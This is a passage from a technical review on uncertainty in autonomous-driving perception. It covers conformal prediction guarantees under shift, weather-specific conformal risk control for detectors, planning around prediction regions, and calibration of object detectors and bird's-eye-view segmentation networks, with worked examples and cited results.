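A developer may want a car to slow down for sensor noise but ask for help with an unknown object. The car then needs separate estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, but many methods produce estimates that rise and fall together. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (Paplhám, Waegeman et al., 2026) cites a benchmark of 19 methods in which the rank correlation between the two estimates was at least 0.78. The benchmark study concluded that both estimates captured much the same thing.

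Some correlation between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty is unavoidable, because difficult images are often both ambiguous and easy to misjudge. The earlier benchmark, *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024), found correlations of up to 0.45 on ImageNet between epistemic estimates and the actual ambiguity in human labels. The two were easier to separate when the estimates came from different parts of the network, such as distance in feature space for epistemic uncertainty and the softmax output for aleatoric uncertainty. The entropy formula, by contrast, computes both from the same outputs. Even so, *VOLTA* (2026) cites a comparison of four sampling methods in which ensembles separated the two best.

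Paplhám and colleagues tested 14 methods on images labelled by many people, including 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs with about 50 labels each. They used each class's share of an image's labels as its true probability and measured regret, the part of a network's expected loss that a perfect predictor would avoid. If 70% of people see a pedestrian and 30% a cyclist, a network that predicts 0.70 and 0.30 has zero regret, even though the image is ambiguous. A network that predicts 0.95 and 0.05 has a regret of 0.32 nats.

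The actual aleatoric and epistemic parts had a correlation of 0.87 on these photographs, so a high correlation between a method's estimates of them does not prove that the method has failed. The parts differed more clearly on two other datasets, where separate estimates could have helped. But the best weighted combination of a method's two estimates came only 4% and 9% closer to the ideal trade-off than its best single estimate.

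The ranking of methods also depended on the test. On CIFAR-10, the ranking by novelty detection was almost unrelated to the ranking by regret, with correlations of 0.18 for similar unfamiliar images and 0.04 for very different ones. The ranking for a confidence gate, which should reject the predictions with the highest expected loss, had a correlation of 0.96 with the ranking by regret. A method that detects unfamiliar images well may therefore be a poor choice for detecting errors.

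Paplhám and colleagues also prove that an ideal gate should threshold total uncertainty, with equal weight on the aleatoric and epistemic parts, if it only has to keep the average loss low at a given acceptance rate. Extra weight on the epistemic part helps only if the gate must also limit regret. The basic decision to proceed or slow down therefore does not require separating uncertainty caused by fog hiding a pedestrian from uncertainty caused by too little fog in the training data.

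## Prediction sets with a coverage guarantee

Conformal prediction returns a set of answers instead of a single one and, unlike recalibration and ensembles, doesn't try to make the network's confidence accurate. For an image, the set is a list of classes, and for a pedestrian's future position, it is an area on the ground. The method guarantees that the set will contain the true answer in at least a chosen share of cases, called the coverage, even if the network is badly overconfident. The guarantee holds only if new cases come from the same conditions as the held-out cases used to calibrate the method, and those conditions often change as a vehicle moves.

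### From ranked errors to a set

The usual version, split conformal prediction, starts with a trained network and $n$ labelled cases that the network did not see in training. Engineers choose an error score that rises as an answer fits the network's output less well. They compute the score of the true answer in every held-out case and sort the scores from lowest to highest. If $\alpha$ is the share of misses they will accept, the threshold is the score with rank

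$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. For a new input, the set contains every answer that scores at or below the threshold. With 999 held-out cases and $\alpha = 0.1$, the threshold is the 900th score.

Suppose a network forecasts where a pedestrian will be in two seconds, and the score is the distance between the forecast and the actual position. If the 900th smallest of the 999 errors is 0.8 metres, the set for each new pedestrian is a circle of radius 0.8 metres around the forecast, and the planner keeps the car outside that circle.

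*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues, 2019) gives a short proof of the guarantee, based on counting ranks. If the new pedestrian's case and the 999 others are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally probable, the new error is equally likely to take any rank from 1 (the smallest) to 1,000. The pedestrian is inside the circle if that rank is 900 or lower, which has a probability of 90%. The proof does not depend on how good the network is. A forecaster that assumes every pedestrian stands still also achieves 90% coverage, but its circles might have a radius of 3 metres.

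For a classifier, a simple score for each class is 1 minus its softmax output. If the threshold is 0.85, the set contains every class with an output of at least 0.15. An image with outputs of 0.55 for "pedestrian", 0.30 for "cyclist" and 0.10 for "road sign" gets the set {pedestrian, cyclist}. An overconfident network often gives the true class a very small output, which raises the threshold and enlarges the sets. No set can contain the right answer if the object belongs to none of the network's classes.

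High coverage also requires enough data. A 99.9% target needs at least 999 held-out cases, and with exactly 999 the threshold is the largest error among them. With fewer, the rank exceeds $n$ and the set has to include every possible answer.

### Good average coverage can hide bad conditions

The 90% coverage is an average over all cases. If 85% of a car's driving is by day and 15% is in night rain, coverage of 99% by day and 40% in night rain averages about 90%. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives a medical example in which a doctor's 95% intervals are wrong for every patient under 25 but right often enough for older patients to average 95%.

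The 90% coverage is also an average over possible held-out sets. For any particular set of 999 cases, the true coverage is usually between 88% and 92%.

The coverage guarantee also may not hold among the frames that pass a confidence gate. Suppose a car proceeds only when its prediction set contains "clear" and no other class. At 90% coverage, 100 of 1,000 sets can omit the true class. If 300 of the 1,000 sets are {clear} and all 100 misses are among them, one in three of the car's decisions to proceed is wrong, even though overall coverage is 90% as promised.

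Sets that adapt to the input reduce the unevenness. Engineers can divide each error by the standard deviation that the network predicts for that input. A threshold of 2 then gives a radius of 0.5 metres where the predicted standard deviation is 0.25 metres, and 1.6 metres where it is 0.8. In *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction*, Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues (2026) tested this on the boxes that a detector draws around road users in three driving datasets. For 90% coverage of the whole box, they required 97.5% for each of its four coordinates, so that the four chances of a miss add up to no more than 10%. Adaptive widths raised the overlap with the true boxes by up to 19% compared with fixed widths, without reducing coverage, including in a test on data from a different source. But if the predicted standard deviation is too small in night rain, the adaptive sets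 are too small there as well.

### Why no method can promise coverage for every input

A stronger guarantee would give 90% coverage for each individual input, whatever the data distribution. Barber and colleagues restate a theorem that if inputs vary continuously, any method with this guarantee must produce intervals whose expected length is infinite at almost every input, which makes the guarantee useless in practice. The same camera image almost never occurs twice, so held-out data cannot rule out an abrupt change in outcomes at exactly that image, and only an interval of unlimited length would cover every possible change.

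Barber and colleagues then proved that a weaker version of the guarantee is hardly better. It requires a miss rate of at most $\alpha$ in every group of inputs that makes up at least a share $\delta$ of the population. A crude way to achieve this is to lower the overall miss rate to $\alpha\delta$. Even if all the misses fall in one such group, its miss rate is then at most $\alpha$. Guaranteeing 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least 1% of driving would then require 99.9% coverage overall. If the errors are normally distributed, this doubles the width of every interval, even on clear days. According to the theorem, no method can provide the weaker guarantee with intervals much shorter on average than those of the crude method.

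Engineers can work around this problem by defining the groups in advance. They can calibrate separate thresholds for day, night, rain and fog, and use the largest applicable threshold where groups overlap. Barber and colleagues show that this gives useful intervals if the family of groups is simple enough for the amount of held-out data. The guarantee applies only to the groups that were defined. *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025) still treats the impossibility result as a fundamental limit on methods that make no assumptions about the data.

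### What fog does to the guarantee

Exchangeability fails when a car enters fog, because its next errors will tend to be larger than the earlier ones. If the pedestrian forecast's errors follow a two-dimensional normal distribution and fog doubles them all, a circle that covered 90% of pedestrians in clear weather will cover 44% in fog.

How far coverage can fall depends on the total variation distance between the two conditions, which is the largest difference between any one event's probabilities under them. If all held-out cases come from one distribution and the distance to the new one is 0.3, coverage cannot drop from 90% to below 60%. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) proves a looser bound that also allows each held-out case to have its own distribution. Neither bound helps much in fog, because clear and foggy images are so easy to tell apart that the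 distance is close to 1 and the guaranteed coverage is zero.

Tibshirani and colleagues restore the guarantee under changed conditions by weighting each held-out case and setting the threshold from the weighted scores. The weight $w(x)$ is the probability of the case's input under the new conditions divided by its probability under the old ones. In an experiment on the noise of aircraft wings, ordinary conformal intervals with a 90% target covered 90.2% of unshifted cases and 82.2% of shifted ones. Weighting by the true ratio raised coverage of the shifted cases to 90.8%.

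Weighting reduces the effective size of the held-out set. If 10% of 1,000 held-out images show fog but half of the new images do, each foggy image gets a weight of 5 and each clear one 0.56. The usual formula for effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$, then gives 360. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) has an example in which the largest ratio is about 21, and any bound that scales with this ratio effectively divides the size of the held-out set by that number. Weighting cannot correct for fog if the held-out set contains no foggy images.

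Engineers must also know the ratio or estimate it from unlabelled images of the new conditions, and a car has no such images when it first meets those conditions. The method assumes that the relation between input and answer stays the same, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains. Weighting does not correct for a change in this relation, for example if pedestrians with the same recent path start to run when it rains.

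A more cautious option is to set the threshold large enough for the worst condition. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) tested this with an image classifier in 100 test environments. Ordinary conformal prediction missed its coverage target in some environments. The worst-case threshold met the target in all 100, but its prediction sets were larger than necessary, with coverage far above the target.

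**Adapting from mistakes.** Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, drop all assumptions about how the data change. Their method adjusts the miss rate $\alpha_t$ that it uses to pick the threshold after each prediction:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the target, $\gamma$ is the step size, and $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 if the last set missed the true answer and 0 otherwise. With a target of 0.1 and their step size of 0.005, a miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.0045, which enlarges the next set, and a hit raises it by 0.0005. They tested the method on stock market volatility, where it kept coverage close to 90% through the 2008 financial crisis, while a fixed threshold did not.

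With these settings, the average miss rate over $T$ predictions is guaranteed to be within $181/T$ of the target. Coming within one percentage point therefore takes 18,100 predictions, or two and a half hours at two predictions a second. The sets grow only after a miss, so when a car drives into fog, errors occur there before the sets adjust. Starting from 0.1, $\alpha_t$ would fall below zero after 23 misses in a row. The set would then be infinite, leaving the planner no path outside it. A larger step size reacts faster but makes the sets swing between too large and too small.

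Useless sets can also meet a long-run coverage target. For example, a method achieves 90% coverage if it gives a set containing every possible value nine times out of ten and an empty set the tenth time. The method also requires feedback on whether its sets contained the true outcome. A car's sensors can record where a pedestrian went two seconds after a prediction, but if the detector misses an object entirely, the system may never register the error.

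### Limiting the share of missed objects

Coverage counts each set as right or wrong. A developer of a detector would rather limit the share of objects it misses, and conformal risk control can do this. Angelopoulos and colleagues consider a setting $\lambda$ that makes the system more cautious as it increases, and a loss that never rises as $\lambda$ increases and never exceeds $B$. If $\hat{R}(\lambda)$ is the average loss on $n$ held-out cases, the method picks the smallest $\lambda$ for which

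$$\frac{n}{n+1}\hat{R}(\lambda) + \frac{B}{n+1} \le \alpha$$

The expected loss on a new exchangeable case is then at most $\alpha$. For a detector, the loss is the share of objects missed in an image, and lowering the confidence threshold makes the detector more cautious. To keep the expected share at or below 20%, the average share missed must be at most 19.2% on 99 held-out images, or 19.9% on 999. On a collection of everyday photographs with 80 kinds of object, the average miss rate was 9.96% for a target of 10%.

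The guarantee requires that the loss never rise with caution. This condition can fail in driving, because braking harder reduces the risk of hitting something ahead but may increase the risk of being hit from behind. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that without the condition, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) extends the guarantee to losses that violate the condition, provided that the chosen setting is stable, which roughly means that adding or removing one held-out case has little effect on it.

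### Separate thresholds for each kind of weather

*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* applies conformal risk control to an unmodified camera detector, YOLOv8x, with a separate confidence threshold for each kind of weather. The researchers set the maximum miss rate at 20%. They used DAWN, a set of about a thousand real traffic images in fog, rain, snow and sand, and BDD100K, a much larger driving dataset. For each weather condition, they set the threshold using some of the images and tested it on the rest.

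| Test images | Threshold set on | Share of objects missed | False alarms per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAWN, each kind of weather | The same weather | 18.8% to 19.4% | 1.6 to 6.2 |
| DAWN, fog | All four kinds together | 25.1% | not given |
| BDD100K, night | Clear days | 28% to 36% | not given |
| BDD100K, night | The same night conditions | within 20% | 43 to 117 |

The detector's miss rate stays within the guaranteed limit only in conditions the detector was calibrated for. With a threshold calibrated on clear days, the miss rate at night exceeded the limit by 8 to 16 percentage points. Even when the calibration data mixed fog with other conditions, the miss rate in fog exceeded the limit in 98% of 200 random splits of the data. None of the tests applied a weather-specific threshold to weather missing from the calibration data, and exchangeability gives no reason to expect such a threshold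 to keep the miss rate within the limit there.

At night, the correction resulted in up to 117 false objects in each image. A planner that treated them all as real would have almost no free road left, although a tracker might remove some of them. Even at the lowest threshold, between 11% and 18% of objects went undetected, so no threshold could meet a stricter limit on missed objects. The car must also select the right threshold for the weather, and the researchers could not reliably identify fog from camera images.

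They therefore propose a rule that needs no weather label. A second model estimates the probability that each detected box is a real object, and the system keeps the box if the probability is at least $1/(1+\lambda)$, where $\lambda$ is the number of false alarms a developer would accept to avoid one miss. At $\lambda = 10$ the cut-off is 9.1%. The estimates were well calibrated on new BDD100K images, but in the fog images from DAWN, 17% of the boxes near that cut-off were real. The system would therefore discard objects that it should keep at $\lambda = 10$. A guaranteed miss rate for this rule is only planned, and it would again require held-out images from each condition.

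### Planning around prediction regions

In *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2022) built a planner that keeps a vehicle outside conformal circles around pedestrians' forecast positions. A trip is safe only if every circle contains the pedestrian's actual position, so they divided the allowed 5% failure rate by the number of time steps. This makes the circles large. In a simulated intersection with four pedestrians, they used 30 time steps and 1,500 held-out trajectories, so each radius was the second-largest error in the held-out data.

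In a simpler simulation with three pedestrians, the circles covered the whole trajectory in 498 of 500 tests, or 99.6% against a target of 95%. Planning the entire route at the start gave an average penalty of 414, based mainly on speed. Replanning at every step with new, smaller circles reduced the penalty to 367. At the intersection, the circles left no path for a route planned entirely at the start. With replanning, the car came too close to a pedestrian in 1 of 100 runs.

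Those 100 runs do not test the theorem exactly as stated. To find a path at every step, Lindemann and colleagues used the smallest radius calculated for each forecast distance and let the planner break the safety constraint at a penalty. They also calibrated for 30 steps, although each run lasted 60. The theorem assumes that the car's movements do not affect how pedestrians walk, which is least plausible when the car is close to them.

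Using a single score for the whole trajectory avoids dividing the allowed failure rate among the time steps. *JEPA-Shield* (2026) scores each trajectory by the largest normalised error over all time steps of the vehicle's planned path, and uses the conformal threshold of these scores to build a tube around the path. With 1,500 held-out trajectories and a 95% target, the threshold would be the 1,426th score, whereas dividing the failure rate would require nearly the highest. The tube can still be wide for a lorry with a trailer, because a small uncertainty in direction creates a large uncertainty in the position of the trailer's far end.

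*When Environments Shift* (Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) addresses changes in traffic. The planner measures a quantity such as traffic density, uses a generative model to create synthetic trajectories for that density, and calibrates its prediction regions on them. It adds a margin for the difference between synthetic and real behaviour. In simulation, this method kept the promised level of safety under several shifts, while the planner of Lindemann and colleagues had more violations. The guarantee holds only if the margin covers the true difference, and the vehicle must be able to measure whatever has changed.

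*Conformal Decision Theory* (Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) adjusts decisions directly instead of using prediction sets. Its controller makes a robot's planner avoid people more strongly after the robot has been within 2 metres of someone, and less strongly after it has kept further away. An error in forecasting a distant pedestrian therefore does not slow the robot down, whereas with adaptive prediction sets it enlarges every region. The paper compares the two approaches on one crowded scene of recorded pedestrians.

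| Planner | Time to goal | Collision | Closest approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| No avoidance | 8.6 s | yes | 0.16 m |
| Adaptive prediction sets | 24.7 to 26.7 s | yes | 0.79 to 0.80 m |
| Conformal controller | 16.2 to 20.0 s | only at the slowest step size | 0.61 to 1.27 m |
| Maximum avoidance | never arrived | no | 2.27 m |

The controller was faster and avoided collisions at three of its four step sizes. But its guarantee concerns the average distance over time, and in the run with the collision that average was 3.3 metres, above the required 2. The theory also assumes that a cautious enough setting makes the robot safe within a fixed number of steps, and in the experiment stopping did not always do so. When the prediction sets left no path, the robot stood still, and the recorded pedestrians, who could not react to it, sometimes walked into it.

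## Measured calibration of detectors, segmentation and motion forecasts in driving

In tests on driving data, the confidence of some recalibrated camera detectors is off by only about ten percentage points on average, even in new cities or simulated fog. Networks that map the area around a car are often better calibrated. But the same camera detectors can miss more than half of the objects in a new dataset, and most calibration scores do not count missed objects. Networks also tend to be poor at detecting kinds of objects that were not in their training data.

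### What counts as a correct detection

A detector returns a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence, whereas an image classifier gives one answer per image. Testers must therefore decide which boxes are right before they can measure a detector's calibration. They compare each box with the true box around the object using intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A box of the right size that sits a fifth of its width too far to the left has an IoU of 0.8/1.2 = 0.67. Testers often count a box as correct if its class is right and its IoU is at least 0.5.

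This rule penalizes small objects more heavily. Shifting a box sideways by two pixels leaves an IoU of 0.96 for a car 100 pixels wide, but only 0.5 for a person 6 pixels wide. *Correctness Metric Matters* (2026), which studies people in infrared images taken from drones, describes IoU as stable for cameras on vehicles but unusable for the tiny figures in drone images.

The most common calibration score for detectors, detection ECE (D-ECE), works like ordinary ECE but replaces accuracy with precision, the share of reported boxes that are correct. Suppose a street contains ten pedestrians, and a detector reports five boxes at confidence 0.8, of which four are correct. Its D-ECE is zero, although it missed six of the ten people. Missed objects don't affect the score because they have no box and therefore no confidence. Testers need a separate measure of missed objects, usually recall, which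 is the share of real objects that the detector finds (0.4 in this example).

D-ECE also ignores how well a box fits. Oksuz, Joy and Dokania (2023), in *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration*, therefore proposed a localisation-aware error, which compares confidence with precision multiplied by the average IoU of the correct boxes. Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of Object Detectors*, simplified it so that confidence should equal the IoU itself, with an IoU of 0 for boxes that match nothing. For $K$ classes, with the boxes $D^c$ of class $c$ sorted into bins $D^c_j$, their version is

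$$\mathrm{LaECE}_0 = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\sum_{j}\frac{|D^c_j|}{|D^c|}\,\bigl|\mathrm{conf}(D^c_j) - \mathrm{IoU}(D^c_j)\bigr|$$

where conf and IoU are averages over the bin. In one of their street images, a detector found two cars with IoUs of 0.74 and 0.48. The three measures call for different confidences:

| Measure | Ideal confidence, first car | Ideal confidence, second car |
|---|---|---|
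| D-ECE | 1 | 0 |
| Localisation-aware error | 0.74 | 0 |
| Simplified version | 0.74 | 0.48 |

The second car is real and the detector roughly located it, but under the first two measures a perfect confidence score would lead software to dismiss it. The simplified version keeps information a planner could use, but a confidence of 0.48 no longer means a 48% chance that a car is there. Software that needs that probability would require a different correction.

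Both localisation-aware measures average over classes, so poor calibration on rare bicycles still affects the result when most objects are cars. *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (2022) also recommends assessing each class separately. *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* (2020) measures calibration by the box's horizontal position, vertical position, width and height as well as by confidence, since a detector may be overconfident only about small boxes near the edge of the image. The amount of data needed grows quickly with the number of quantities, and using five bins for each of these five gives 3,125 bins to fill.

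Some detectors also output an uncertainty for each box's position. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* cites a test on everyday photographs in which position intervals from a deep ensemble contained the true box only 21% of the time, against a target of 90%. Conformal intervals did so 88% of the time. Those intervals are given only for objects that the detector has found.

### How the threshold changes the verdict

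A detector's calibration score depends on which boxes the tester includes. Many papers compute D-ECE on boxes with confidence above 0.3 but measure accuracy on the 100 highest-scoring boxes in each image, so the two measurements cover different sets of boxes. Kuzucu and colleagues compared five detectors on everyday photographs and found that Rank & Sort R-CNN had the worst D-ECE of the five at a confidence threshold of 0.3 but the best at 0.7.

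Including more boxes can also make a detector look better calibrated than it is. Oksuz and colleagues added one-pixel boxes with confidence 0 to a detector's output. The boxes matched no objects, so their confidence was correct, and the average calibration error fell although the detector had not improved. Real detectors also produce extra boxes like these. On photographs with about seven objects each, a detector called ATSS returned 86 boxes per image and had a localisation-aware calibration error of 7.7%. When a threshold reduced the output to six boxes per image, the error rose to 18.3%.

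Both groups therefore judge detectors at the threshold a deployed system would use. They choose the threshold for each class by minimising the localisation-recall-precision error (LRP), which counts false boxes $N_{FP}$, missed objects $N_{FN}$ and the position error $E_i$ of each of the $N_{TP}$ correct boxes:

$$\mathrm{LRP} = \frac{N_{FP} + N_{FN} + \sum_i E_i}{N_{FP} + N_{FN} + N_{TP}}$$

In the example with ten pedestrians, if each correct box has an IoU of 0.8, and therefore a position error of 0.2, the LRP is (1 + 6 + 0.8)/11 = 0.71, mostly because of the six misses.

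### From one driving dataset to another

Oksuz and colleagues trained two detectors on nuImages, a driving dataset, to find vehicles, pedestrians and bicycles. They tested them on 45,000 images from another dataset, BDD100K, which comes from different cities and cameras and includes night and bad weather. Before recalibration, the localisation-aware calibration error on the new images was 26.5% for Faster R-CNN, an older two-stage design, and 16.8% for ATSS. Faster R-CNN was overconfident and ATSS underconfident, although both were trained on the same images.

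Recalibration on held-out nuImages data removed much of both errors. A straight-line correction for each class reduced them to 9.8% and 9.0%. Isotonic regression did about as well, but its error on the held-out data was misleadingly low. For Faster R-CNN, it was 0.0% on those images, which had been used to fit the correction, and 10.2% on the new dataset.

The next table adds the errors that calibration leaves out, because a developer who saw only the figures above might conclude that the detectors had coped well with the change of city. Its second and fourth rows show results for the same images with artificial corruption such as blur, noise, snow and fog. The small differences from the figures above arise because the detectors could now reject images that seemed too unfamiliar.

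| Detector and test images | Calibration error | False boxes | Missed objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, new cities | 9.5% | 13.2% | 58.1% |
| Faster R-CNN, with corruption | 7.2% | 12.2% | 74.7% |
| ATSS, new cities | 8.8% | 14.2% | 55.7% |
| ATSS, with corruption | 6.8% | 14.3% | 72.5% |

With corruption, both detectors missed about 17 more objects in every hundred, yet their calibration error fell, probably because hard objects dropped below the confidence threshold and left the easy ones to be scored. If these rates applied to 1,000 real objects, Faster R-CNN would report about 483 boxes in the new cities, 64 of them false. With corruption it would report about 288, 35 of them false. The boxes sent to the planner would be as trustworthy as before, but they would cover 166 fewer real objects.

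These tests accepted any box with an IoU of at least 0.1, so strict matching does not explain the misses. Part of the increase in misses under corruption comes from rejected images, whose objects count as missed except at the most severe corruption level. But most of the misses were already present before the images were corrupted.

The threshold also contributed. Oksuz and colleagues had chosen it on nuImages, and a threshold chosen this way normally produces similar rates of misses and false boxes. On everyday photographs from a new dataset, Faster R-CNN's miss rate was 52% and its false-box rate was 49%. On the new driving images, the rates were 58% and 13%. The best thresholds for those images differed from the chosen ones, especially for bicycles. A lower threshold would recover some objects but add false boxes, and choosing it requires labelled images from the new conditions. It would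 not recover objects for which the network proposes no box at all, as in the night tests in the previous section.

Confidence did well at a different task in the same study, recognising images from outside driving. Oksuz and colleagues averaged the confidence of the three most confident boxes in each image and treated a low average as a sign that the image was unfamiliar. For both detectors, this score separated driving scenes from pictures of animals, house numbers and other objects with an AUROC above 0.97. They attribute this to training on up to about a thousand times as many image regions without an object as with one, which teaches a detector to give most things low confidence.

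That result is weak evidence about scenes with a strange object on an otherwise normal road. The unfamiliar images contained no vehicles, pedestrians or bicycles, whereas a sofa on a motorway usually has cars around it. The three most confident boxes would then mark cars, and their average confidence would be high whether or not the sofa was there.

### Clear weather, corruption and simulated fog

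Kuzucu and colleagues ran a similar test on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes, with a transformer-based detector called Deformable DETR. They fitted each correction on ordinary Cityscapes images, then applied it unchanged to corrupted images and to Foggy Cityscapes, which adds computer-generated fog to the same kind of scene. Cal-DETR, in the second row, is instead designed to improve calibration during training. The table shows the simplified localisation-aware error, with the LRP in brackets.

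| Method | Ordinary images | Corrupted images | Simulated fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 20.3% (57.2%) | 21.4% (80.2%) | 18.5% (69.4%) |
| Cal-DETR | 21.3% (56.9%) | 23.0% (80.8%) | 20.0% (71.0%) |
| Platt scaling | 9.6% (57.2%) | 17.7% (80.2%) | 11.3% (69.4%) |
| Isotonic regression | 9.0% (56.8%) | 16.4% (80.5%) | 10.0% (69.5%) |

The fog results are good evidence for recalibration. Isotonic regression fitted on ordinary images roughly halved the calibration error in fog, leaving it only one point higher than in clear conditions. The detector itself performed worse in fog, as measured by LRP, even though its calibration error after correction barely changed. Under the broader set of corruptions, the same correction lost most of its advantage.

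The simulated fog was also simple. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* notes that the method behind Foggy Cityscapes adds uniform daytime fog to clear photographs. Real fog can be patchy, and it may come with darkness, glare and wet lenses. The paper also notes that real test sets are small; one, Foggy Driving, has only 101 images.

The corrections helped less with individual boxes than with averages. Isotonic regression reduced the average gap between a box's confidence and its IoU only from 26.0 to 23.7 points on ordinary images, and from 22.3 to 21.2 in fog. On corrupted images the gap rose slightly. If half the boxes at confidence 0.6 have an IoU of 0.4 and the other half 0.8, their average IoU is 0.6 and the bin is perfectly calibrated, but every confidence in it is off by 0.2. Such individual errors matter when a planner has to steer the car past a particular cyclist.

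Platt scaling resembles temperature scaling but adds a constant. If $p$ is the old confidence and $\sigma$ is the function $1/(1+e^{-x})$, the new confidence is

$$p' = \sigma\bigl(a\,\sigma^{-1}(p) + b\bigr)$$

Temperature scaling is Platt scaling with $b = 0$. It leaves a confidence of 0.5 unchanged at any temperature, so it cannot correct boxes at 0.5 whose average IoU is 0.3. Platt scaling with $a = 1$ and $b = -0.85$ maps 0.5 to 0.3. Temperature scaling in its usual form, with one temperature for all classes and boxes, left the Cityscapes error at 20.9%. Fitting a separate temperature for each class, using only boxes above a threshold, reduced the error to 12.7%, and adding the constant $b$ reduced it to 9.6%.

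The choice of held-out images for recalibration also affected the results. Earlier papers had often recalibrated Cityscapes detectors on BDD100K images. When Kuzucu and colleagues did this with temperature scaling, the calibration error stayed at 21.0% and the LRP rose from 57.2% to 60.3%, because the thresholds chosen on BDD100K did not suit Cityscapes. On everyday photographs, isotonic regression raised D-ECE from 12.8% to 14.2% when fitted on a mismatched dataset, but lowered it to 1.3% when fitted on a matching one.

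Earlier studies had also trained uncorrected detectors too briefly, which made them look worse than necessary. With four times as much training and larger images, Deformable DETR's D-ECE on Cityscapes fell from 13.8% to 2.9%, better than Cal-DETR's 4.0% under the same conditions. The detector is well calibrated by D-ECE without any correction, but its error is 20.3% by the simplified localisation-aware measure. Both figures are valid. They differ because D-ECE ignores box position and pools the classes, so a claim about a detector's calibration means little without the name of the measure.

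### Maps of the area around the car

Segmentation networks label every pixel of an image or every cell of a map. *Predictive Uncertainty Quantification for Bird's Eye View Segmentation* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests networks that combine six camera views into a map seen from above. For nuScenes, a dataset of real drives in Boston and Singapore, the map covers 100 by 100 metres in cells half a metre wide. In one version of the task, the networks identify cells that contain a vehicle, and in the other, they identify cells that are drivable road.

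They compared several network designs, including Lift-Splat-Shoot (LSS), which estimates the depth of each pixel, and the Cross-View Transformer (CVT), which learns how the camera views relate to the map. They also compared ordinary cross-entropy with focal loss, which replaces $-\log p$ with

$$-(1-p)^{\gamma}\log p$$

The extra factor shrinks the loss on examples where the network is confident in the right answer. With $\gamma = 2$, the loss at $p = 0.5$ is a quarter of the usual value, and at $p = 0.9$ it is a hundredth. Raising a correct confidence from 0.9 to 0.99 therefore reduces the loss only slightly, which weakens one cause of overconfidence. The table gives the ECE on nuScenes as a fraction.

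| Network | Vehicles | Drivable road |
|---|---|---|
| LSS, cross-entropy | 0.0089 | 0.045 |
| LSS, focal loss | 0.0030 | 0.027 |
| LSS, focal loss, ensemble of three | 0.0023 | 0.031 |
| CVT, cross-entropy | 0.0037 | 0.050 |
| CVT, focal loss | 0.0034 | 0.046 |
| CVT, focal loss, ensemble of three | 0.0024 | 0.026 |

Nearly all cells are empty, so the tiny errors for vehicles don't show that the networks detect them well. If vehicles filled 2% of the cells, a network that predicted "no vehicle" everywhere with confidence 0.98 would have an ECE of zero without detecting any vehicles. An ECE of 0.0089 over 40,000 cells adds up to the equivalent of about 355 cells, while a car 4.5 metres long and 2 metres wide covers 36. The maps were also inaccurate. The cells that LSS marked as vehicles had an IoU of only 0.33 with the cells that vehicles actually occupied.

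The road results are more informative, because road is much more common and the networks mapped it better, with IoUs of about 0.62 to 0.78. Across all the methods tested, the networks' confidence was off by an average of 1.6 to 5.7 points. That is good calibration for uncorrected networks on real streets, though the test scenes came from the same dataset as the training scenes.

Calibration was also steady across conditions included in the training data. Yu and colleagues trained on ten combinations of weather and sunlight and on several towns in the CARLA driving simulator. The standard LSS network's ECE for vehicles stayed between 0.0030 and 0.0035 in each of the ten conditions and in each of four towns. The low share of vehicle cells also keeps these figures small, but it does not explain why they varied so little.

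The networks' uncertainty was less reliable for ranking their errors. For the standard LSS network on nuScenes, it separated wrong cells from correct ones with an AUROC of 0.91. A threshold set to catch 95% of the wrong cells would also flag 23% of the correct ones, or roughly 9,000 cells in every map. Focal loss reduced that share to 20%. A vehicle could not stop for every flagged cell, although it might ignore those outside its path.

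### Unfamiliar objects on the road

Yu and colleagues also tested whether the networks' uncertainty can identify objects of a kind missing from their training data. They removed every frame with a motorcycle from the nuScenes training set and checked whether uncertainty was higher in the cells that motorcycles occupied. In CARLA, they placed deer or kangaroos in the scene.

Without special training, every method did poorly. The AUROC for motorcycles was 0.58 with the standard LSS network's softmax entropy and 0.39 with an ensemble of three. The ensemble's members therefore usually disagreed less on a motorcycle than elsewhere, possibly because they disagree most about the edges of ordinary vehicles but all treat the motorcycle as background. Ensembles had been among the best calibrated methods on the same dataset, so good calibration on familiar objects did not predict good performance on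 this test.

Training the networks on other unusual objects greatly improved the results. The best method was an evidential network, trained with a version of focal loss, that learned to output no evidence for these objects. The table gives results for the LSS design. The last column is the share of familiar cells wrongly flagged as unfamiliar when the threshold catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones.

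| Unfamiliar object | Practice objects | AUROC | Familiar cells flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorcycle (softmax entropy) | none | 0.58 | 80% |
| Motorcycle (ensemble) | none | 0.39 | 98% |
| Motorcycle | bicycles | 0.93 | 22% |
| Barrier | traffic cones, movable objects, motorcycles | 0.90 | 27% |
| Deer | bears, horses, cows, elephants | 0.96 | 18% |
| Kangaroo | bears, horses, cows, elephants | 0.88 | 37% |

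The practice objects helped most when they resembled the test object. A network that had practised on horses and cows recognised a deer as unfamiliar more easily than it did a kangaroo. Developers can collect many kinds of practice object, but a hazard the car meets on the road may resemble none of them.

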